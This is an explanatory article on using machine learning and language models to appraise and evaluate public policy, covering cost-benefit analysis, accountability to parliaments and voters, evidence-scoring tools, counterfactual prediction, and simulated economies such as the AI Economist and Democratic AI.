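# Using artificial intelligence to design and evaluate public policy, and what it means for democratic accountability

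## Policy evaluation, machine analysis and democratic accountability

Policy evaluation is the systematic assessment of a policy's design, implementation and outcomes, before or after it takes effect. Governments evaluate policies to learn what works and to account for the money they spend and the rules they impose. Economists, statisticians and social researchers have long used surveys, administrative records and earlier studies to do this. Governments and researchers now propose to automate parts of the work. In this field, machine analysis means using machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), simulation or language models to produce findings or recommendations about policy. The best-known tool is the large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt.

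Elected governments have to give reasons for what they do, and many of those reasons come from policy evaluations. Changing how governments produce evaluations therefore affects how well parliaments, courts and voters can hold them to account.

### Appraisal, evaluation and the counterfactual

Suppose a region is considering free bus travel for people under 25, at a cost of £20 million a year, to help them into work. Before the region decides, analysts can predict and compare the effects of the free pass, half-price fares, extra early-morning buses and no change. This is called ex ante appraisal. If the region introduces the pass, analysts can try to establish what it caused once it has run for a few years, which is called ex post evaluation.

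The British civil service has a manual for each. The UK Government's *Green Book* (2026) covers appraisal and reserves the word "evaluation" for the period after a proposal has been approved. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026) covers evaluation and uses the word in the wider sense given above, for work before, during and after a policy's introduction. Both manuals describe a cycle of six stages, which real policies seldom follow in order: rationale, objectives, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation and feedback. For the bus pass, the rationale might be that young people in outlying towns turn down jobs because they cannot afford the journey. The objective would specify how much employment should rise and by when. Appraisal compares ways of achieving that rise. Monitoring counts passes and journeys while the scheme runs, evaluation estimates what difference they made, and feedback applies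 the findings to the next decision.

Ex post evaluation covers several questions. A process evaluation of the bus pass would examine delivery, including whether young people knew about the pass, whether the application form put them off, and whether the buses ran when shifts began. An impact evaluation would estimate how many people found work because of the pass. A value-for-money evaluation would assess whether the region could have spent the £20 million better.

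Evaluators have to work out how much of a change the policy caused. Suppose the share of the region's under-25s in work rises from 60 to 63 per cent in the two years after the pass begins. If a recovering economy would have added two of those points anyway, the pass accounts for only one, though the regional government will be tempted to claim all three. What would have happened without the policy is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the region cannot both have the pass and not have it, so evaluators can only estimate it. They might hand out the first passes by lottery and compare winners with losers, or compare the region with a similar one that kept its fares. If nobody identifies a comparison group or records conditions before the pass begins, evaluators may be unable to recover that information later. Appraisal needs a counterfactual too. The Green Book uses "business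 as usual", the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue, and British officials must keep it in the final comparison even when it fails to meet the objectives.

For that final comparison the UK Government recommends social cost-benefit analysis. Analysts list the main costs and benefits of each option for society as a whole, including those that fall on households and businesses, and express them in pounds where they can. They strip out general inflation and then discount later amounts, on the principle that people prefer to have benefits sooner and costs later. Subtracting discounted costs from discounted benefits gives the net present social value:

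NPSV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. The benefit-cost ratio is the discounted benefits divided by the discounted costs. Because past appraisals have tended to be too optimistic, analysts must also raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates. They then calculate the switching value, the point at which a change in a key assumption would make the option no longer worth the money. If an analyst values each additional young person in work at £10,000 a year, treats the whole £20 million as a cost and counts nothing else, the switching value for the bus pass is 2,000 additional young people in work.

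British ministers consider more than the benefit-cost ratio when they choose between options. The Green Book defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that also covers effects with no price, risks, the burden on public finances, and how gains and losses are distributed between groups and places. A ratio cannot settle whether a 26-year-old jobseeker should pay full fare so that a 19-year-old student can travel free. Analysts advise on such questions, and the people who have to defend the answers in public decide them.

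### What machines do in this work

Five kinds of machine analysis recur in the proposals.

| Kind | What the system does | What it might produce for the bus pass |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence synthesis | Finds, screens and summarises existing studies | A digest of what earlier free-fare schemes did for employment |
| Causal estimation | Estimates the counterfactual from data, and from it the policy's effect | The youth employment rate to expect had fares stayed the same |
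| Simulation | Plays out a policy on a model of a population or an economy | A forecast of who would use the pass and who would still drive |
| Drafting | Writes, checks or prunes legal and regulatory text | Eligibility rules, with a list of older rules they contradict |
| Comment analysis | Groups and summarises what people say in consultations | The main complaints in several thousand replies |

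Synthesis, simulation, drafting and comment analysis are mostly useful before a decision, and causal estimation after it. The stages overlap, since an estimate of what last year's scheme achieved is evidence for next year's appraisal. Evaluators who use machine learning still have to work out what would have happened without the policy. Machine learning can help them find a better comparison group, or notice that a policy works for some people and fails for others, but the UK Government warns in the Magenta Book that techniques based on statistical association alone cannot establish causes.

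Machine analysis of policy is easy to confuse with the evaluation of AI projects and with automated decision-making about individuals. The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* covers the evaluation of AI projects, such as testing whether a job centre's chatbot helps people into work. Such an evaluation studies the AI system itself, whereas machine analysis uses AI as a tool to study policy. Automated decision-making about individuals includes benefit-fraud scoring. *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, describes its best-known failure, a Dutch system that wrongly accused 26,000 families of cheating on childcare benefits. A person accused by such a system at least has a decision to appeal against. If an analysis persuades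 a minister to cancel the bus pass, it affects every young person in the region, but they may have no individual decision to appeal against.

### Accountability as a relation between actor and forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. Researchers can apply this definition to actual institutions. It is narrower than politicians' usage, which covers almost anything that sounds like good government. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties. An ombudsman who cannot impose fines can still obtain redress, and a minister may have to explain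 a failure on television.

The definition excludes publication and consultation, both of which governments like to describe as accountability. Publishing a document is transparency, and a forum may need the document, but publication alone obliges no one to answer questions about it. Consultation on the bus pass lets the public comment before the decision, while accountability, as Bovens understands it, comes mainly afterwards and includes judgement and possible consequences. A government could therefore use machines to read every comment it receives without becoming more accountable.

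In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate much of it to ministers, who in turn delegate to civil servants. Political accountability runs back along this chain. Civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at elections. Ministers and members of parliament are therefore both actors, who give account, and forums, which receive it. Forums outside this chain include courts, which apply legal standards, auditors, who examine spending and effectiveness, and professional bodies, which judge their own members.

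Policy analysts sit near the bottom of the chain and usually bring machine findings into it. In the region with the bus pass, an analyst asks an LLM to summarise the research on free fares. According to the summary, such schemes raise youth employment. A senior official shortens it to a paragraph in a briefing, the minister turns the paragraph into a sentence in a speech, and the assembly approves the £20 million. A year later, an assembly member asks how the minister knew that the scheme would work. The question goes back through the official to the analyst, who has to be able to explain which studies the system used, which it left out and why it gave weaker studies as much weight as it did.

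An AI system has no obligation to answer for its analysis and no career or reputation to lose, so it fails Bovens's test for an actor, and a person must answer in its place. The UK Government's Magenta Book also requires evaluators to take responsibility for their process and outputs rather than delegate it to a model, and to ask themselves whether they understand the work well enough to stand behind it. This is hard to do because evaluators may have to vouch for analysis they can neither inspect nor repeat. The same guidance acknowledges that the training data of commercial models are often hidden, that developers update models without notice, and that an identical prompt can produce a different answer the next day.

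So many people already contribute to a public decision that outsiders struggle to establish who did what, which Bovens and others call the problem of many hands. Machine analysis is likely to make this worse by adding the company that trained the model, the contractor that adapted it and whoever wrote the prompt. The company and the contractor may answer to the government under a contract, but they are outside the chain of accountability to voters.

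Four terms name the ways in which the chain can fail at this point:

- Opacity is the condition in which people who rely on an analysis, or whom it affects, cannot find out why it reached its result, whether because the owner keeps the method secret or because nobody can follow it.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to its rejection.
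- Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge an analysis and have it changed, and a government can fail to provide it even where officials understand the analysis perfectly well.
- Delegation of judgement occurs when a system settles, in law or in practice, a question that an answerable official is supposed to decide. It needs no statute. A minister who always takes the option at the top of the machine's list has delegated, whatever the law says about who decides.

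### How far governments have gone

Governments have so far used AI much more to deliver services than to evaluate policies. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025), the widest international survey, covers 200 use cases in 11 functions of government. Policy evaluation has 5 cases, the fewest of any function, compared with 45 in public services, 29 in civic participation, 25 in justice and 21 in regulation. Tax administration and anti-corruption work have the next fewest, with 9 each. The report's text mentions only a "few initiatives" in policy evaluation. The exact counts come from its chart, which Gillian Dorner (2025), then an OECD deputy director, reproduced with numbers in the slides for a talk, also titled *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*.

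Five in 200 understates the overall share of machine analysis. The OECD sorted cases by function, and most of those that assist policymaking fall under regulation and civic participation, which include drafting tools and comment analysis. When it sorted the same cases by activity, those that assist policymaking made up roughly 20 to 30 per cent, close to the share of comparable work in separate databases for the European Union and for Latin America and the Caribbean. Neither figure measures how common the practice is among governments. The OECD assembled its cases from desk research, official contacts and submissions, and cautions that the findings do not generalise. Delegates also told it that administrations stop reporting older tools once they become routine.

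The little evaluation work that uses AI is mostly experimental. The OECD's online overview, *Policy evaluation*, gives four examples, only one of them from a national government. Norway's auditor general used machine learning to classify more than 300,000 police cases while assessing the country's efforts against cybercrime. The other three examples come from the European Commission, the World Bank and the OECD itself. The overview attributes the slow start to poor data, evaluators' limited knowledge of AI and a lack of training designed for them. Pilots that never expand are also a problem in government AI more generally, according to the OECD (2025).

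These counts go no later than the first half of 2025, when generative tools were rare in government. One European database classed 61 of its 1,343 cases as generative AI. Official guidance has changed since then. The UK Government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists AI among six subjects with substantive changes in the manual's first revision since 2020. The new guidance suggests that the British government expects its evaluators to use these tools, but it does not show how many do.

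Supporters of wider use of AI in policymaking argue that it can give governments faster and broader evidence, let officials test a reform on a simulated population before imposing it on a real one, help write regulations and cut unnecessary ones, and let officials hear far more of what the public has to say. Opponents reply that deciding whose interests count, and for how much, is a political judgement, and that officials accountable to voters should not delegate it to an unaccountable system.

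## The case for machine analysis as faster and broader evidence

Evaluators who want to use machine analysis first complain that evaluations take too long. A careful study of the bus pass might need a year of preparation, two years of data and several months of writing, and by the time it appears the regional assembly may have renewed the scheme or abolished it. The OECD acknowledges that evaluations often reach decision-makers too late to be useful. Supporters argue that if machines made evaluations quicker and cheaper, officials could correct a policy while it was still running.

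*Artificial Intelligence and the future of evaluation* (Jacob, 2025) considers a move from "augmented" to "automated" evaluation. The OECD credits Jacob with the idea of a "Dynamic Public Policy Cycle", in which decision-makers receive findings at several stages, rather than near the end as in the conventional cycle, and adjust or redesign the policy almost in real time. For the bus pass, analysts might link pass records to monthly employment data and notice by the fourth month that hardly anyone in one town travels before 7 a.m., because no bus runs. The region could then add a bus that autumn instead of waiting for a final report three years later.

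Some results take time, however fast the software is. Nobody can know in month four whether a 19-year-old who has just started work will still have the job in two years, so the dynamic cycle suits questions about delivery better than questions about lasting effects. Governments also already have a quick method, the rapid evaluation, which Australia, for instance, has used to inform urgent decisions. Rapid evaluations rely mainly on qualitative data, such as interviews, and the OECD thinks AI could make them more robust and more common.

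Evaluators also complain that they have too much to read. Alberti and Lineham's *AI for development evaluation* argues that in foreign aid, manual reviews and fieldwork cannot keep pace with the demand for evidence. The OECD projected that official aid would fall by 9 to 17 per cent in 2025, after a 9 per cent fall in 2024, so donors badly need to know which projects deserve the remaining money. Finland's foreign ministry has responded with OpenEval, an AI-assisted platform for finding evidence in past evaluations, and a United Nations evaluation office has built a tool that maps and summarises such evaluations.

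The OECD suggests that a researcher who now writes a few reviews could instead check and build on dozens of machine-written ones. This saves time only if checking a review takes much less work than writing it, and there are few good figures on that. Jasper, Wagstaff and Hansrod (2025), in *UK Perspectives on Program Evaluations and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed eight evaluators at Shared Services Canada, a federal agency. The evaluators described notable gains in efficiency, but Jasper and colleagues could not measure the time saved precisely because the evaluators differed in their skill with the tools and their trust in them.

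### How Policy Atlas sorts and scores evidence

The British innovation foundation Nesta built Policy Atlas, an open-source tool, to read evidence at this scale. The tool gathers evidence on what governments around the world have tried and summarises it by type of intervention, as Nesta explains in *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*.

An official in the region with the bus pass might ask Policy Atlas how to raise employment among young people in outlying towns. The system retrieves academic papers and policy reports, and two language models process each title and abstract in parallel. GPT-4.1-mini classifies the document as relevant or irrelevant, while GPT-5.2 identifies the kind of evidence it contains, such as a systematic review (a study that gathers the research on a question by a stated method), a randomised trial, an observational study or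 an expert opinion. The system records a reason and a confidence score for each classification, and discards classifications that score below a set threshold. Nesta separates relevance from strength because a document can be entirely relevant without providing good evidence, as with a bus company's press release about free fares.

The category determines a base score, from one star for expert opinion to five for a systematic review. Nesta adapted this ranking from hierarchies of medical evidence and the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which grades studies by how well they can establish causes. It widened the ranking to include policy documents and qualitative research. Fixed rules adjust the base score. For example, a study that claims to measure cause and effect loses marks if its sample is small.

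Next, the system extracts each document's interventions, outcomes, effect sizes and main conclusions. Nesta originally designed this step for single studies, and it worked poorly on systematic reviews, which combine results from many studies. Reviews now go through a separate process.

Finally, Policy Atlas groups documents into themes, such as free fares or wage subsidies, and scores each theme. It takes the highest score among the theme's qualifying documents, then caps it if the theme depends on a single study, small samples or very few documents. Suppose the free-fares theme contains one large trial worth four stars, three surveys worth two each and a dozen opinion pieces worth one each. An average of about 1.4 stars would hide the strength of the trial. Policy Atlas starts from four instead, and the cap for single studies might reduce that to three. The score measures how strong the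 evidence is, not whether the policy works, so a hurried reader could mistake a high score for a recommendation even if the trial had found that free fares do nothing for employment.

Nesta first tried a simpler method, known as LLM-as-a-judge, in which an LLM used a scoring guide to award each document up to five stars. The model handled the variety of documents poorly and rated them inconsistently. Users could not always tell how it had reached a rating, so they had little basis for disputing one. In the current version, a user who doubts a score can see how the system classified the document (as an observational study, for example), read the stated reason and check it against the abstract.

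The classification is still wrong fairly often. Nesta compared it with human labels on 90 documents from its three fields of work, and GPT-5.2 matched the human label on 69 of them (76.7 per cent). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 84 per cent. Nesta also used these documents to choose the best of six combinations of model and prompt, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the one chosen.

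Some of the 21 errors may have been harmless. Policy Atlas gives the same score to randomised trials and to quasi-experiments, which imitate a trial using existing data, so mistaking one for the other doesn't affect the score. Classifying an opinion piece as a systematic review would matter more, because a theme takes its score from its highest-rated document. Even a correct label identifies only the type of study, not how well it was done, and a careless trial with 5,000 participants can look much like a careful one from the abstract alone.

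### The value choice in a hierarchy of evidence

Any hierarchy of evidence ranks studies by how well they answer a particular kind of question. Policy Atlas ranks them roughly by how well they show that an intervention caused an outcome. That ranking is right for a region that wants to know whether a bus pass raises employment. But although Policy Atlas gives an international review of trials five stars, twenty interviews in one town will be more useful if the region wants to know why so few people there have applied for the pass.

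Nesta concedes that its hierarchy reflects "a particular evidence-based worldview". It suggests that policymakers in adult social care may want qualitative evidence because they need to know how people experienced a service as well as whether it had an effect. A small study of those experiences might deserve no penalty for its size, while the penalty should perhaps be heavier in education, where trials often have too few participants to detect an effect. Policy Atlas currently applies one order to every field but still shows lower-ranked documents so that users can weigh them differently.

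The order affects which policies appear to have good support. Researchers can hand out bus passes by lottery, but they cannot easily do the same with a new railway or a change in tenants' rights. A government that funded only what scored four stars or more would drift, without any minister announcing it, towards policies that are easy to test on individuals and outcomes that are easy to count. The choice of sources introduces another bias. Alberti and Lineham warn that many synthesis platforms learn from biomedical databases and English-language publications, and so tend to overlook research from the global South and evidence passed on by word of mouth.

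Dzebo and Kappe (2026), in *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*, turn choices of this kind into numbers. Their database at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) scores policies out of 100 based on what auditors and evaluators wrote about them. A passage that describes a policy as effective scores 90, partially effective 60 and not effective 10. Outcomes make up half of the basic score, and process, including whether the government engaged the people affected, makes up the other half. A policy that did everything it promised without consulting anyone therefore loses marks. Another researcher could reasonably give outcomes three-quarters of the weight, which would change the ranking of policies. Dzebo and Kappe also caution that a low score may reflect a failed policy or an incomplete report. Because they publish the values for each category, anyone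 who disagrees can at least recalculate the scores, which Nesta's users could not do with only a star rating.

### Predicting what would have happened without the policy

Evidence synthesis relies on existing evaluations. Machine learning can also help with new evaluations that have no comparison group, by predicting what would have happened without the policy. For example, if the region gave the pass to everyone under 25 at once, there would be no lottery losers to compare with the winners.

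In the simplest version, analysts collect data from before the policy on the outcome, Y, and on a set of predictors, X. For youth employment, X might include national employment, vacancies in other regions and the number of people of each age. The analysts train a model, f, to predict Y from X, and test it on earlier periods that they kept out of the training. Once the pass has begun, they feed the new values of X into the old model. The model has learned only from years without the pass, so its prediction serves as the counterfactual:

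estimated effect in year t = Yₜ − f(Xₜ)

A conventional regression can do the same job, but machine learning spares the analyst from specifying in advance how each predictor affects the outcome. The software tries many possibilities and keeps those that predict best on data it has not yet used.

The subtraction measures the policy's effect only if the relation between predictors and outcome stays stable. If a large warehouse opens in the same month as the pass and no predictor records it, the warehouse's jobs will count as an effect of the pass. The policy must also not affect the predictors. An analyst might include the number of bus journeys, since employment and travel rise together, but the pass itself increases journeys. The extra journeys would raise the model's estimate of employment without the pass, so the subtraction would understate the pass's effect. Finally, new values of X must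 lie within the range in the model's training data. A model trained in calm years offers little guidance in a recession.

Suppose that 42,500 young people are in work in the scheme's second year, and the model predicts that 41,000 would have been without it. The estimated effect is 1,500 more young people in work, at a cost of about £13,300 each if the scheme costs £20 million a year. Suppose the model typically missed by 1,000 when the analysts tested it on earlier years. The true number without the scheme could then easily have been 40,000 or 42,000.

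| Young people in work without the pass | Effect of the pass | Cost for each additional young person in work |
|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 500 | £40,000 |
| 41,000 | 1,500 | about £13,300 |
| 40,000 | 2,500 | £8,000 |

The central estimate of 1,500 additional young people in work falls short of the pass's switching value of 2,000, but the gap is well within the model's ordinary error, so the analysis cannot show whether the pass was worth the money. It is also only weak evidence that the pass worked at all. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000, it would miss by 1,500 or more in either direction in about 13 years out of 100 with no policy in place. A minister who claims 1,500 jobs without mentioning the model's past errors makes the result sound much firmer than it is.

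Evaluators can reduce the problem with even an imperfect comparison. In a 2019 study of schools, the economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues trained models on data from before an intervention, then compared the prediction errors in schools that received it with those in schools that did not. For the bus pass, the analysts could build the same kind of model for a neighbouring region of similar size that kept its fares. If employment there also exceeded the prediction by 600, something common to both regions would probably explain that much of the difference. The estimate for the pass would fall to 900, and the cost for each additional young person in work would rise to about £22,200.

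### The carbon tax on British power stations

The OECD's example of counterfactual prediction is a study of Carbon Price Support, a tax the UK introduced in April 2013 on fossil fuels burned in power stations. Every fossil-fuelled station in the market faced the tax, so evaluators had no untaxed British stations for comparison. Emissions fell sharply after 2013, but gas prices also fell by nearly half by 2016, while coal prices hardly moved. Gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal for the same electricity, so cheaper gas would have cut emissions somewhat even without the tax.

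Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2021), in *How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?*, used data on each power station's hourly output from 2009 to 2016. They took their predictors from an economic model of the electricity market: demand, temperature, the capacity available at each station, and the price of coal relative to gas, including the cost of carbon. They thought it would be "highly problematic" to let an algorithm choose the predictors without any theory. They then trained a separate model for each station with LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks or removes the influence of predictors that add little.

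The tax rate changed only once a year, too seldom for a model to learn much from it. Fuel prices change daily, however, and a rise in the price of coal relative to gas affects a power station's costs through the same channel as the tax. Abrell and colleagues could therefore train on data from before and after 2013, and let the models learn how stations respond to relative fuel costs in general. For each hour under the tax they made two predictions, with the tax and with the tax set to zero, and subtracted one from the other:

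estimated effect = f(X, with tax) − f(X, without tax)

This differs from the simple formula, which subtracts a prediction from what actually happened. Abrell and colleagues call that formula naive because the model's prediction error ends up in the result. If a model overstates a station's output by 50 megawatt-hours in both predictions, the error cancels out. This requires that the size of the error not depend on the tax. Abrell and colleagues could not observe the error in a world without the tax, but they found almost no correlation between the errors they could observe and relative fuel prices.

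They estimate that between 2013 and 2016 the tax reduced the output of coal-fired stations by 46.3 terawatt-hours, about 15 per cent, and raised that of gas-fired stations by 45.6 terawatt-hours. They modelled each station separately and did not require total supply to match demand, so the closeness of the two figures is some evidence that the models were sound. Emissions from the power sector were 6.2 per cent lower than they would have been without the tax, at an average cost of about €18 for each ton avoided. The annual reduction varied from 1.7 per cent in 2013 to 11.9 per cent in 2015, mostly because of changes in relative fuel prices. When gas is already cheap, many coal stations stand idle even without a tax, so a higher tax does not always bring a larger cut. A government setting the rate would need to know how the effect varies with fuel prices, which a single average would not show.

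The economist Marion Leroutier built the counterfactual differently and found a much larger effect. In *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, she compared the UK with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mixture of other European countries without the tax, and found that emissions fell by 20 to 26 per cent a year on average between 2013 and 2017. Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. Leroutier's figure includes the closure of some high-emission plants. Abrell and colleagues assume that a European directive on air pollution caused the closures in their period, count only the switch from coal to gas among stations still open, and describe their estimate as a lower bound. A minister could honestly cite either study. More computing power would not settle which estimate to use, because the studies differ on why power stations closed.

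Machine learning did not make this evaluation quick, either. The data end in 2016, the working paper appeared in April 2021, and Abrell and colleagues published the journal version, with the same estimates, in 2022. Energy UK's *The importance of carbon pricing to the UK* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the British government had decided to phase out the tax, with 2028 as the proposed date. The method could run much faster, because power stations announce their output to the grid operator hour by hour, and an analyst with a trained model could have updated the estimate every month. Jacob's dynamic cycle depends on such a record, which few other policies leave. Statisticians usually measure youth employment in a single region with a sample survey, whose monthly figures would be too noisy to show an effect of 1,500 people.

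### Tests of machine-assisted evidence reviews

The most direct test of machine synthesis would be to give a machine and a team of researchers the same question, and have experts judge the two reviews without knowing which was which. Recent studies have used less demanding tests, measuring how closely software agrees with people on parts of the job or how useful researchers said it was.

Software does best at finding and labelling documents. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group has experimented with LLMs since 2023 and judges them partly by recall, the share of relevant studies that the model finds, and precision, the share of its selections that are relevant. For the first search in a structured literature review, the group's evaluators considered a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 sufficient. If 100 relevant studies exist, a model at that level selects 125 documents, of which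 75 are relevant. Researchers can discard the other 50 by reading them, but they never see the 25 relevant studies that the model missed. If most of those were in Spanish, or reported failures, the review would be biased, and nobody could detect the bias from the results. The group requires higher values for judgements with more at stake, such as whether a portfolio of projects met its targets.

Dzebo and Kappe report similar agreement on a far larger body of text. SEI's software extracted 81,758 summaries from 2,164 audits and evaluations covering 116 countries, and agreed with human coders about 85 per cent of the time. Cleaning the documents and extracting tables and figures separately raised the average number of summaries per document from 21 to 35, which suggests that the earlier version missed much of what the reports contained.

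SEI then used smaller language models to classify the summaries, because an LLM would have cost more and could give different answers for the same text. Dzebo and Kappe tested these classifiers on between 67 and 102 hand-labelled summaries for each of nine variables. They report an average accuracy of 90 per cent, but the figures in their table average about 85 and range from 78.6 to 90.1. Accuracy was lowest for effectiveness, which records whether a policy achieved its aims.

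Researchers were less impressed when they used such tools for whole reviews. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial among people who write evidence reviews for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, usually in six working days. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers tried a chat assistant, an academic research assistant and a program for systematic reviews on 19 pieces of work. They rated the tools "ideal" for 4 of the 19, "tolerable" for 1, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for 3. The tools helped most when researchers were getting to know a subject, and least with judging the quality of sources and writing the review. The researchers' comments were 44 per cent positive and 6 per cent negative on speed, but 22 per cent positive and 28 per cent negative on quality.

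These ratings are the opinions of ten people about software that is now old, and nobody compared finished reviews. The researchers could not upload documents to the tools or use AI to write the text, so they did not test all the software's features. Avis and colleagues also describe two other researchers who advised against using ChatGPT for literature reviews after it invented most of its references, then recommended it two years later when a newer version found real and influential papers. The ratings might well be higher today, but the software may struggle for longer with questions that require judgement about fragmented and disputed evidence, and the Foreign Office asks many of these.

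Literature reviews similarly distinguish between summarising and synthesising. Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, surveyed published research for UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, on behalf of the Innovation and Research Caucus, a group of academics. They concluded that LLMs can reliably summarise large documents but are "much less reliable" for evidence synthesis, where the writer has to decide what conflicting studies show as a whole. They ran no test of their own and describe the evidence as sparse. Branchini and Vallina Acha (2025), in *Use and application of artificial intelligence in public policy evaluation*, examined 27 studies, mainly about employment and social inclusion, and found that evaluators mostly used AI in a supporting role, with people directing and checking it. They worked the same way, using two LLMs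 for some of the sorting and preliminary synthesis and cross-checking the content.

For *Using AI in Evaluation*, Salihu, Nafizah and Jibril (2025) surveyed the literature and then interviewed evaluators in consultancies, government and universities. In some areas, the evaluators' use of AI had moved ahead of the published research, particularly in synthesising qualitative evidence. Almost all of them wanted to keep a person in charge of the work.

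## The case for testing policies on simulated populations

Analysts can estimate a policy's effects from observed data only if some government has already tried it. To test an untried policy, they can build a model of a population, apply the policy to it and measure the results. If a bus pass proves too expensive for the simulated region, no real passenger loses a service. Analysts can also compare far more designs than any government could pilot. They can run the same population with and without the pass, and so observe the counterfactual directly. The difference between the two runs is the pass's exact effect in the model, but its usefulness for real policy depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

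Simulations differ in how they determine people's behaviour. Microsimulation mostly holds behaviour fixed, reinforcement learning lets software agents learn it from rewards, and large language models derive it from their training text.

### Microsimulation

Finance ministries and research institutes have used microsimulation for decades to cost changes to taxes and benefits. They start with a survey of several thousand real households, which records incomes, rents and ages. Each household has a weight, the number of similar households it represents. The software works out every household's income after taxes and benefits under the current rules, does so again under the proposed rules, and adds up the differences:

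total gain = Σ wₕ [Yₕ(new rules) − Yₕ(current rules)]

Here wₕ is the weight of household h and Yₕ is its income after taxes and benefits. Suppose the region considers giving the bus pass only to under-25s in households with less than £30,000 a year, and treats the fares they save as income. Three households in the survey might look like this:

| Household | Weight | Yearly income | Young person's yearly fares | Gain from the pass |
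|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | £22,000 | £600 | £600 |
| B | 300 | £29,500 | £500 | £500 |
| C | 400 | £31,000 | £700 | £0 |

Together they represent 1,200 households, which would gain £450,000 a year. The table also shows a flaw in the design. If someone in household B got a £600 pay rise, the household would lose a pass worth £500. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and an analyst can test a threshold of £35,000 in seconds.

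The basic method assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. Household B doesn't turn down overtime to stay below the threshold, and the young person in household A makes no extra journeys. This assumption is acceptable for estimating who gains from a tax cut in its first year. But the bus pass is meant to change behaviour, and the method cannot estimate how many young people would find work. Analysts can add behavioural responses to the model, but they usually estimate them from past data.

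### The AI Economist and its objective

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to train simulated taxpayers and a simulated government at the same time. In the simulation, four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some workers earn more per house than others, so the skilled workers learn to build while the unskilled learn to gather and sell materials. At the start of each simulated year, the government, called the "planner", sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally.

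Each worker tries to maximise a utility that rises with money, C, and falls with labour, L:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

The constant η makes each additional coin worth a little less than the one before. The planner looks for the tax rates, τ, that maximise social welfare, W, while the workers adjust to those rates:

maximise W(τ), given that each worker maximises its own u under τ

Somebody has to define W before the search can begin. Zheng and colleagues tried two definitions, which a longer version of the paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), writes out in full:

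W₁ = Σ ωᵢuᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ

W₂ = equality × productivity

W₁ adds up the workers' utilities and gives poorer workers more weight. In W₂, productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same.

The planner was first tested on a simple economy for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived a formula for the best tax rates, and it found almost the same rates. In the larger world with four workers, it beat Saez's formula by 8 per cent on W₁ and 12 per cent on W₂. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led that worker to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the poorest.

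A small invented example shows how much depends on W. Suppose two tax schedules leave four workers with these incomes:

| Schedule | Incomes | Productivity | Equality | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 10, 10, 10, 50 | 80 | 0.50 | 40 |
| High tax | 14, 14, 14, 22 | 64 | 0.875 | 56 |

A planner that maximised total income would correctly choose the low tax, and one that maximised W₂ would correctly choose the high tax. The results of the experiments also depended on the objective. Saez's rates always scored better than a simplified version of the American federal income tax on W₁, but often worse on W₂. With ten workers, the planner learned different tax schedules for the two objectives. Choosing between the definitions is a political decision about how much output to give up for equality, and here researchers made it when they wrote the reward function.

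A high score also doesn't make a policy acceptable. In the review *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from this project and the next one described here, point out that the AI Economist's plan had marginal tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes. They doubt voters would tolerate it. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real-world use.

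### Democratic AI and the votes of participants

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a study led by DeepMind researchers, replaced the formula for welfare with votes. Four people play an investment game for real money. In each round, one "head" player receives 10 coins and three "tail" players receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent and is then shared out by a redistribution rule. If the rule rewards people who contribute nothing, contributions collapse, and if it takes too much from the head player, that player stops contributing.

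The researchers first recorded thousands of people playing, and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. Reinforcement learning then searched for the rule, m, that would win the most votes from these virtual players:

maximise E[v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄]

Here vᵢ is 1 if player i prefers m to a rival rule and 0 otherwise, and E is the expected value. Finally, new groups of real people played under both the AI's rule and a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

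| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Shares decided by trained human players | 63.3% |

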